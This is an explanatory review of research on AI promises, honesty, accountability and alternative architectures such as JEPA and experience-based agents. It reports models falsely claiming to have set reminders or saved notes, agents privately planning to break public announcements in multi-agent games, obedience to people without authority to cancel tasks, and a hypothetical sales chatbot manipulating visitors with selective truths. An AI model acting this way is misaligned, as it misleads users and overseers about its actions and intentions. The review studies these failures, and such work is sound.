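A clerk who promises to phone tomorrow can normally do it, but a chatbot with no scheduling tool does nothing until the user writes again. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that a system has no means of keeping. The study gave language models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which had no tools and no information about when they would run, made empty promises in 37.2% of replies. In another 8.7%, they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder.

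The automatic checker that counted these failures was somewhat too strict, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5% after the most cautious correction. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies and usually replied that it couldn't help. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge in the experiment, so its score deserves some caution.

Developers in 2026 can give a model a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass a request to human staff, but the model still has to use them. With a memory tool, the open models failed in 28.8% of replies, and in 10.4% they said they had saved something when they hadn't. Telling the models that they ran only when the user wrote to them cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Tang and colleagues also had the models rewrite replies that the checker flagged, which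 removed most failures when the models had no tools. But the user then learns only that no reminder is coming, and still has to remember to pay the rent.

Memory also leaves it unclear who made the promise. A name such as "Claude" lets people stop using a model that misleads them, and the company can retrain it, but Schlangen points out that this gives only "some semblance of accountability" for the model as a whole. It doesn't provide accountability for a particular claim made to a particular user. A developer could also replace the network and keep the old notes. If the notes record a promise to remind Ana and the new network sends the reminder, Ana gets what she was promised, much as a bank honours a loan after the clerk who arranged it has left. Blame carries over less easily, because retraining the new network for the old one's lie would correct one that had not lied.

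### A record of promises

A speaker who has to answer for her words needs to know which of her commitments still hold. Since Charles Hamblin's work in 1970, some theories of dialogue have given each participant a "commitment store", a running list of their commitments. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a practical version in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*

In Wei and colleagues' simulated workplace chat, Alice asks an AI assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Before the agenda is ready, someone tells the assistant not to bother. The assistant owes the booking to Alice, so only she, a person she has named, or someone authorised by company policy can release it from the promise. Her manager can't do so just by outranking her. The researchers varied who cancelled and how, over 1,440 episodes with eight kinds of task, and tested six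 models. They counted two errors: dropping a promise when someone with no right to cancel it said to, and keeping a promise that the right person had already cancelled.

Without a stated policy, some smaller models tended to keep cancelled promises. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task in 69% of cases after the person who had asked for it directly cancelled it. Typically, it acknowledged the cancellation, then did the task anyway a few turns later. Larger models were more likely to obey whoever spoke. When a colleague with no right to cancel the task told them directly to drop it, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Misplaced obedience doesn't explain all of these cases, because the two models also failed to carry out 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request mostly corrected the larger models, but most of the smaller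 models' errors with cancelled promises remained.

Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise, the person they owed it to, and any change. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't take part, because it had never carried out a cancelled promise.

| Model | Kept a cancelled promise, no ledger | Same, with ledger | Correct overall, policy only | Correct overall, ledger only | Correct overall, both |
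|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 4% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 24% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 0% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

The first two columns give results without the policy, for cancellations by the person who made the request or by someone that person had named. The ledger nearly eliminated this error in every model that had made it often, except Llama. But the ledger alone improved overall accuracy only a little. When the wrong person cancelled a task, the models recorded the cancellation as a valid release in 42% to 85% of cases, and then acted on that record. All five models did best with both the ledger and the policy, although only GPT-6 Luna's improvement over the policy alone was clearly outside the margin of error.

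In another test, the researchers supplied a note naming the person the assistant owed the task to, but didn't update it after a cancellation. Gemma kept 74% of cancelled promises, up from 53%, apparently because the note still listed the task as open. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the rate fell to 32%.

This is good evidence that an agent can keep better track of its promises with ordinary software and a clear rule. But the researchers wrote the original promise into the conversation themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a model would stand by a promise it had chosen to make. Claims of fact would also be harder to manage than promises. A museum's chatbot might record that it told Ana the museum was open on Mondays. To answer for that claim, the chatbot would have to notice when new information contradicted what it had said, and then find Ana before Monday. A ledger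 makes these steps possible, but someone still has to require the chatbot to take them.

### Penalties that matter to the system

Reinforcement learning already penalises models, in the sense that a bad score changes their parameters. Butlin and Viebahn's view is that this is like recalibrating the thermometer. A penalty during agents' work might be closer to what people face, since it can affect whether others cooperate with them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested this with groups of five agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

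In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all of them would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. When all five agents were Claude, they broke every announcement in the first round, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each round after that. The GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% in every round. In another game, where someone has to make a sacrifice or the whole group loses, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 10% of its announcements in the first round to over 30% a few rounds later. The prospect of losing trust therefore made some models more reliable in some games, but developers can't count on it.

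In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents' private plans had already described more than 90% of the breaches. This looks like deliberate deception, although the written plans may not have caused the actions. It is also doubtful that the announcements were promises, because nothing in the rules bound the agents to them. Llama agents often announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting differences in winnings lasted all ten rounds. Agents can hardly hold each other to an announcement if they don't agree on what it commits them to.

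An earlier experiment had the same weakness in a stronger form. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of one-round games, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not made these promises themselves.

Even an effective penalty may produce the wrong kind of reliability. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) describes Melanie, who is helpful and truthful towards someone because she plans to win his trust and then steal his money. An agent that told the truth only to protect its reputation could likewise pass every check until lying served it better. And if only a conscious system can have something to lose, making a model answerable for what it says would require developers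 to create a being they could harm. That would be a serious drawback, especially if a person or a company could answer for the model instead.

### Making the operator answer

The law can already require this in some cases. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. The British Columbia tribunal hearing the case took this to imply that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

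A misled person often needs compensation most. But in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), Löhr argues that chatbots leave a different kind of responsibility gap from self-driving cars. After a crash, people ask who is to blame for the harm. A speaker also owes a particular hearer something even if no harm results, such as giving reasons for a claim or keeping a promise. Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy doesn't close this gap, and that the responsibility seems to fit the chatbot itself best. This leaves a choice between denying that chatbots really speak and broadening our idea of responsibility.

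The airline case partly supports this. The airline had to pay, but no employee had decided to tell the passenger about the fare or could give his own reasons for doing so. Still, companies often take on obligations through statements that no single employee would defend, and courts can handle such cases. Liability is weakest where no company is speaking about its own business. If a general-purpose chatbot gets the place of Balzac's wedding wrong, its developer hasn't obviously made any commitment about Balzac. If someone runs an open model on her own computer, she is both the user and the operator who would have to answer to the user.

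According to Schlangen, making the chatbot a legal person wouldn't solve this problem, because legal personhood ultimately depends on human beings, such as a company's chief executive, and none seems willing to take responsibility. Fenoglio (2026) goes further in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that only the human in a conversation with a language model is accountable, however capable the model becomes. On this view, making a commitment means having a position among people who assess one another, and no test of a model's behaviour could show that the model has such a position.

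Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. If they could, answerability would differ from the other three requirements for meaning what you say. Engineers could supply the memory and the ledger, but other people would have to start holding the system to what was in them.

### The case against building artificial speakers

Schlangen would rather make it obvious that nobody is speaking. A chatbot could call itself "this machine" instead of "I", avoid words such as "think" and "want", and use sounds that no person would make. Schlangen also recommends using chatbots where their output is soon checked, as when a program either runs or doesn't, so that a false claim has little time to do damage. Researchers don't yet know whether such systems would be pleasant enough to use. Even ELIZA made users feel understood, so changing the pronouns may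 not be enough.

Schlangen is less hopeful about other remedies, arguing that raising accuracy above 95% works only for trivia and still guarantees nothing about a particular answer. Schlangen also objects that adding a source to each claim only adds a second claim, about the source, that is just as unreliable. This second objection goes too far, because a reader can check the source even if the chatbot can't answer for anything.

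Stone and Stojnić point out that true speech can still manipulate, a problem that neither sources nor ledgers would solve. Suppose a museum's chatbot has learned that visitors buy the more expensive ticket if it mentions the queue for the cheaper one. The queue exists, so the chatbot has nothing to withdraw, and an auditor checking its record would find only true statements. The problem is the reason for choosing them. A clerk who did this would at least have to face a visitor who asked why she had mentioned the queue. If the chatbot's behaviour comes from a reward for sales, that question is better put to whoever set the reward.

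Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that it is clear what honesty would require of a chatbot. On their account, an honest act gives another person reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Trust is more than reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have relied on his walks to set their clocks, but he wouldn't have betrayed them by oversleeping. So honesty applies only to something it makes sense to treat as a person. This creates a difficulty for Bengio's Scientist AI, which is supposed to be safe partly because it is honest and partly because it is not an agent. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think its designers should speak of reliability instead.

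For systems that do present themselves as someone to trust, what counts as honest depends on their role. A lawyer in court may keep quiet about facts that would hurt her client, but a friend who did the same might be deceiving you. A teacher who privately rejects evolution can honestly teach it, because her pupils rely on her for the science and not her own opinions. Anthropic's published description of how it wants Claude to behave compares Claude to a "brilliant friend" with the knowledge of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues ask whether that means one role or several. If Claude has several, it needs a way to tell which one a user is addressing, sometimes within a single conversation. If it has one, the role is new and has no settled rules. The danger is greatest when a question could be academic or come from someone in distress, since a frank answer that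 suits a seminar could seriously harm a person in crisis.

This problem is smaller for a chatbot with a narrow job. A visitor who asks a museum's chatbot whether the museum opens on Mondays knows what the chatbot is for, and the museum can publish which of its answers it will take responsibility for. A general-purpose assistant may give legal advice and comfort in the same conversation, and the user may not know which profession's duties, if any, someone has accepted on its behalf.

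## Extending the language model or replacing it

If a museum takes responsibility for its chatbot's answers, visitors have someone to complain to, but the chatbot works the same way as before. Researchers who want to change the system disagree about how much of the current design is worth keeping. Some expect larger models and more post-training to supply what is missing. Others want a system that learns from video or from the results of its own actions, with a small role for today's language models or none.

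### Keeping the design

The case for keeping the present design is that it has improved quickly at things nobody programmed it to do. One example is its progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026. The test puts an agent into interactive environments without stating any rules or goal, so the agent has to find out what its actions do (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). In early results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

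That score comes from a simple harness that lets a model keep notes from one move to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. Harnesses like OpenAI's can also preserve a model's reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

The other main example comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

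OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", meaning artificial general intelligence. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this is a claim about how people will look back on the moment, not a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI. One could extend Brockman's optimism to meaning, though he wasn't talking about that. If training taught a model to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, further training might teach it to intend things and stand by them, without anyone designing a part for this.

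Astra's method of solving the puzzles gives this some support, because it wrote itself compact symbolic notes on details such as the lengths of the moving parts and which control did what. Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He also warns that nobody knows how robust the ability is, or much about how the system works. Still, a language model in a harness wrote the notes, so critics can no longer say that such a system cannot build a model of an unfamiliar environment.

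However, a system can solve a puzzle or find a proof without wanting to convince anybody, so these results are evidence that it steadily pursues a goal but not that it intends to communicate. More scale would also add little to reference, since the models' words already refer as English words do, and it doesn't ensure sincerity. Larger models in the MASK tests were more accurate but no more honest, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, still guessed on most of the factual questions it couldn't answer. Better rewards might make models more sincere, and developers can add them without a new design. Answerability would still rest with whichever person or company accepts it.

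This approach keeps today's models intact as the base of the later system. The harness, which is the software around the network, changed Astra's score by 37 percentage points, so if such a system ever came to mean something, the harness might well be part of the speaker.

### Whether long answers must go wrong

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the Turing Award, thinks this approach can't work. "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", LeCun told a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. Suppose that every token has a probability *e* of putting the answer beyond rescue. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

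P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, 37% of 100-token answers are correct, but only 0.7% of 500-token answers are. Cutting *e* to 0.1% raises the share of correct 500-token answers to 61%, but only 0.7% of 5,000-token answers are correct. Training can therefore only postpone the problem.

The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent of each other, and that nothing repairs them. LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

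Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, start with the first assumption. They cite evidence that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that these key tokens carry most of the risk. In "The Prado closes at eight", "eight" matters far more than "at". With *k* key tokens, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. If a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other tokens are almost always right, 64% of answers are correct.

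But in this example, the expected number of errors also falls from five per answer to about half an error. If all five errors fell on the 45 key tokens, each would go wrong 11% of the time, and only 0.5% of answers would be correct. So besides some tokens mattering more than others, either most errors must fall where they do no harm, or the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the latter, because even a book-length argument relies on a limited number of crucial decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

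Errors aren't independent either, which can help or hurt. An average of five errors per answer could mean that nine answers in ten have none and the tenth has fifty. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes once their context contained their earlier ones. The researchers gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task and measured only how well they carried it out. Larger models were just as susceptible to this effect, but written reasoning reduced it.

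The weakest assumption is that nothing repairs an error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats the inability to undo an early error as the main weakness of autoregressive models. A model can't erase a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and continue from a corrected one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance per step of getting back. However long the text becomes, the model is on track about 95% of the time (0.20/(0.01 + 0.20)). Miranda proposes testing whether real systems with an automatic checker fit this pattern better than LeCun's, but reports no results yet.

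*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), however, describes a system that completed a 20-disk puzzle with over a million steps. It asked a language model for each step several times and accepted the first candidate to get enough votes. If single replies were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, the first candidate to get three votes would be wrong about once in 100,000 steps. Voting works because of the same independence that makes long answers go wrong in LeCun's formula. It can't correct a mistake that every reply shares, such as a wrong date learned in training.

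Proofs are another hard test, because a single error can invalidate a proof. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day over a sign error. But a model that made irreparable errors on about 1% of tokens could hardly have solved long mathematical problems. So LeCun's argument doesn't prove that the present design is incapable of producing long, correct answers, although errors do accumulate when nothing checks them.

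Even if LeCun's argument had succeeded, it would have shown only that language models are unreliable. A lecturer who makes a slip every few minutes still means what she says. The reply to LeCun has more to do with meaning, because it depends on correction, and a commitment to truthfulness includes correcting oneself. But a system that votes or backtracks usually corrects itself before the user sees anything, which is a different ability from withdrawing a claim that somebody has already relied on.

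### Predicting the world instead of the words

LeCun left Meta to develop an alternative at a new company, AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. In a lecture in April 2026, he said that current systems "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He also objected that hardly any AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He argued that they need a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the objection for small puzzle environments, but they don't show that a language model can predict what happens when a hand grips a cup.

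LeCun wants such systems to learn mainly from the senses. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in July he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In a later interview, which Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) summarises, he calculated that a language model's training text and a four-year-old's visual input each come to roughly 100 terabytes. The text is twenty to thirty trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second.

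The comparison shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but not that text is insufficient. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what arrived a moment earlier, while text contains only what people thought worth writing down. Blind children also learn to talk, and to mean what they say, without any of the 100 terabytes of visual data.

LeCun's proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Like a language model, it learns by predicting something missing, but it predicts a vector that represents the missing part instead of the part itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of video. LeCun was among them. Each training step works like this:

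1. Software cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A predictor receives these vectors, along with markers showing where the hidden blocks were, and outputs a vector for each hidden block.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip, which gives the vectors that the predictor should have produced.
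5. The loss measures the difference between the two sets of vectors for the hidden blocks.

In symbols, the loss is

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip, y the complete clip, E the encoder, Ē its second copy, P the predictor and Δ the markers. The bars with the subscript 1 mean that one adds up the absolute differences. If the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.9) and the right vector is (0.5, 0.7), the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

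An encoder could make prediction trivial and the loss zero by giving every block the same vector. To discourage this, the designers stop the loss from adjusting the second copy directly ("sg" stands for stop-gradient) and have the copy's parameters slowly follow a running average of the encoder's.

Predicting vectors lets the system ignore what it can't predict. In a video of a ball rolling across a lawn, it can represent where the ball is going without predicting the position of every blade of grass. Assran and colleagues found the resulting representations useful for predicting people's actions in kitchen videos that stopped one second before the next action. They trained a small classifier on the representations and scored how often the right action was among its five best guesses. It scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which used a large language model.

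This first stage doesn't represent the effects of the system's own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore added a second predictor, trained on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm together with records of the arm's position. Given the current image and a possible movement, it predicts the vectors of the next image. To plan, the system chooses the movements *a* that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

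where s is the position of the arm, z represents the current image and z_goal represents a picture of the desired result. It tries hundreds of candidates, searches again around the best ones, carries out the first movement and then looks again. The researchers compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements, on robots in two laboratories that neither model had seen in training.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
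|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Each figure is based on only 20 attempts, and for the last two tasks the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. The planner still clearly did better with objects, but it has the same problem that LeCun criticizes in language models. It predicts each step from its own earlier predictions, and Assran and colleagues report that errors accumulate and make long plans unreliable. Looking again after every movement limits this accumulation, as checking does for a language model.

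### Where language would enter

V-JEPA 2 learns from video without any words. Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to an ordinary large language model to answer questions about a video. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun also co-wrote, makes language part of what the model predicts. A video encoder processes the images, and a predictor combines the result with the user's question to output a vector for the answer. Training compares this vector with a text encoder's vector for the correct answer, using the kind of contrastive loss that matches pictures with captions. A separate decoder turns the predicted vector into words only when text is needed.

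If someone asks what will happen when a light switch is flipped down, "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers. A model trained to predict tokens has to treat them as different outputs, whereas VL-JEPA can represent them by nearby vectors. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same video encoder, data and amount of training. After 15 million examples, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 on a measure of how well captions match human ones, while the token predictor scored 7.1 with twice as many trainable parameters. Both models were small, so the result doesn't show that the advantage would hold for models the size of current chatbots.

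VL-JEPA predicts the right answer as a vector before it generates any words. This resembles models of human speech that start from a message, and the vector is easier to inspect than a plan hidden in a language model's activity. But nothing in VL-JEPA's training concerns the hearer, so the vector, like a chatbot's output, contains no intention to inform.

Such an intention might arise from a planner like the robot's. If a world model could predict how a sentence would change a visitor's beliefs, a planner could choose a sentence that should leave her knowing when the Prado closes. That would come close to satisfying clause (a) of Grice's analysis. V-JEPA 2 is far from doing this because its goals are images, and an image can't show that a visitor knows the closing time. Assran and colleagues leave goals expressed in language to future work.

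JEPAs help most with reference, at least for things a camera can see, because their training doesn't depend on raters. The design has no such advantage for words like "capital" or "justice". It also doesn't ensure sincerity, because a planner that can predict a hearer's beliefs could aim to produce a false belief as easily as a true one. And it doesn't make the system answerable to anyone.

Although LeCun regards language models as a dead end, these systems still use them as components. VL-JEPA's predictor starts from eight layers of Meta's Llama 3. Starting from Llama is not essential, though. When Chen and colleagues started the predictor from random numbers in a smaller experiment, accuracy on questions about images fell by 1.9 points, but classification of videos improved slightly. A later JEPA might retain little of today's language models.

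### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and science. They propose agents that would learn continually, over months or years, from the results of their actions. A language model's parameters, by contrast, usually stop changing before release, and afterwards the model can carry over only what its harness keeps in notes.

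Silver and Sutton's main complaint about present training is that raters judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. A rater who approves a cake recipe after only reading it is guessing how the cake will taste. Silver and Sutton would instead base rewards on what happens when the answer is used, such as how the cake tasted to someone who ate it. For a user learning Spanish, the reward could depend on her exam results.

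Suppose a museum's chatbot learned this way, with a reward that depended on whether visitors found the museum open when they arrived. If the opening hours changed and the chatbot kept giving the old ones, its reward would fall, so it would be rewarded for finding out the new hours. This would supply much of the corrective control that Reynolds finds missing from text-only models and strengthen the case that the chatbot's internal states are about the real opening hours.

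The approach is also the most direct way to give a system lasting goals. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton denied that predicting the next token is a goal in the sense that matters, because the prediction doesn't influence what happens next in the world. His objection is fair for pretraining but not for agents that developers train on results, because these already learn partly from the consequences of their actions. Silver and Sutton would make such learning continuous and give it a much larger role.

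An agent can still have a goal that doesn't involve communication. An agent that runs a greenhouse could learn for years without saying anything, and Silver and Sutton expect some agents to reason in ways quite unlike human language. Language would matter to an agent if its results depended on people. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) develops this idea for an agent with a body and a limited life. It distinguishes being able to produce language, using it for a task, and linguistic agency, in which what an agent says has consequences that shape the agent. A chatbot can do the first two. If an agent's words affected how it fared and what it became, Frankish would have much less reason to say that it was only playing the chat game.

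But consequences don't guarantee honesty, since a chatbot rewarded for ticket sales could learn which misleading remarks increase sales. Continual learning could also make an agent more answerable in one way and less in another. A lasting agent could lose people's trust, which is closer to a sanction than a bad score in training. But its operator would find it harder to vouch for the agent, because the system a customer talks to in June would no longer be the one the company tested in January.

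Researchers disagree about whether such a system would include today's language models. In AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton give as an example, a pretrained language model is the base for learning from experience through reinforcement learning. The system started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more. But in the interview, Sutton doubted that language models are a good starting point, arguing that researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to get stuck with it. If he is right, such a system would not use today's models as a base or a component.

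### Separate models for separate jobs

The remaining approach starts from what a conversation requires. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) argued that language should be one component of a system that represents situations. Schlangen (2023), in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do*, works this out in more detail, in what later became the Situated Agent Model. A speaker needs five kinds of knowledge, which Schlangen calls models:

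- The language model covers how words and sentences express meanings. It isn't a text predictor.
- The world model is general knowledge, such as what a train is and what usually happens at a ticket office. It isn't a predictor of the kind LeCun wants.
- The situation model represents the particular circumstances, including whatever the speakers are talking about.
- The discourse model keeps track of what they have said and how it fits together.
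- The agent model represents the beliefs, desires and intentions of the speaker and the partner.

In *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) says that the first two change rarely and the other three continuously. Four processes keep them up to date: the speaker interprets what she hears as it arrives, learns new facts and words, connects speech with gestures and visible things, and checks with her partner that they have understood each other.

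Schlangen illustrates the models with an enquiry about trains. The timetable lists an ICE to Bielefeld at 10 am, an IC to Bielefeld at 3 pm and an ICE to Bremen at 11 am. ICE and IC are types of German long-distance train. A customer asks for a connection to Bielefeld. The system replies that there are three connections to Bielefeld, ICE and IC, and asks which type he would like. He asks for an ICE, and the system tells him there is an ICE to Bremen at 11 am.

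Both replies are good English. The first is false because only two of the three trains go to Bielefeld, so the mistake is in the world or situation model. The second is true, but the system has lost track of where the customer wants to go, so the mistake is in the discourse or agent model.

A system with all five models working would proceed differently. From the first request, the agent model records that the customer wants to reach Bielefeld. The situation model contains two suitable trains, so the system asks which type he prefers, and the discourse model records that this question is open. The system can therefore treat "ICE please" as an answer to that question, not a new request. The agent model adds the preference for an ICE to the wish to reach Bielefeld, and one train in the situation model fits both. The system needs a sentence only at this point, and the language model supplies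 "The ICE to Bielefeld leaves at 10 am." If the customer looks puzzled, the system can check what he understood and try again.

Current chatbots handle such an enquiry easily without five labelled parts, and Schlangen takes no position on whether engineers should build separate modules or train a single network to do everything. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 already work somewhat like a situation model that the language model writes and reads itself. But separate modules would make it easier to check whether a system means what it says. An auditor could compare the sentence about the 10 am train with the situation model, and see from the agent model what the system wanted the customer to know. A rule could then block any statement that the situation model doesn't support.

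Such a design could supply two of the four requirements in an unusually explicit form. The agent model has a place for communicative intentions, and engineers could enforce sincerity through the link between the situation model and the sentence. Both depend on the language module expressing what the other modules contain, which CICERO's language model sometimes failed to do. An entry labelled "intention" would also have to guide the system's behaviour to count as one. The design doesn't by itself explain how the entry for Bielefeld comes to be about the city. That connection could come from the timetable's authors, from a camera or from a world model like LeCun's. An estimator of truth such as Bengio's Scientist AI could help keep the situation model accurate.

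In this system, today's language models would interpret requests and put the answers into words, but they would not decide what to say.

The discourse model would also record what the system had told each customer, which is useful for correcting mistakes. In *On General Language Understanding* (2023), Schlangen expects ordinary engineering to help systems justify their answers, but strongly doubts that commitment "can ever be abstracted away from human involvement". If the system wrongly told a customer that the 10 am train runs on Sundays, it could show him which timetable it used, but he would still need someone to refund his ticket.
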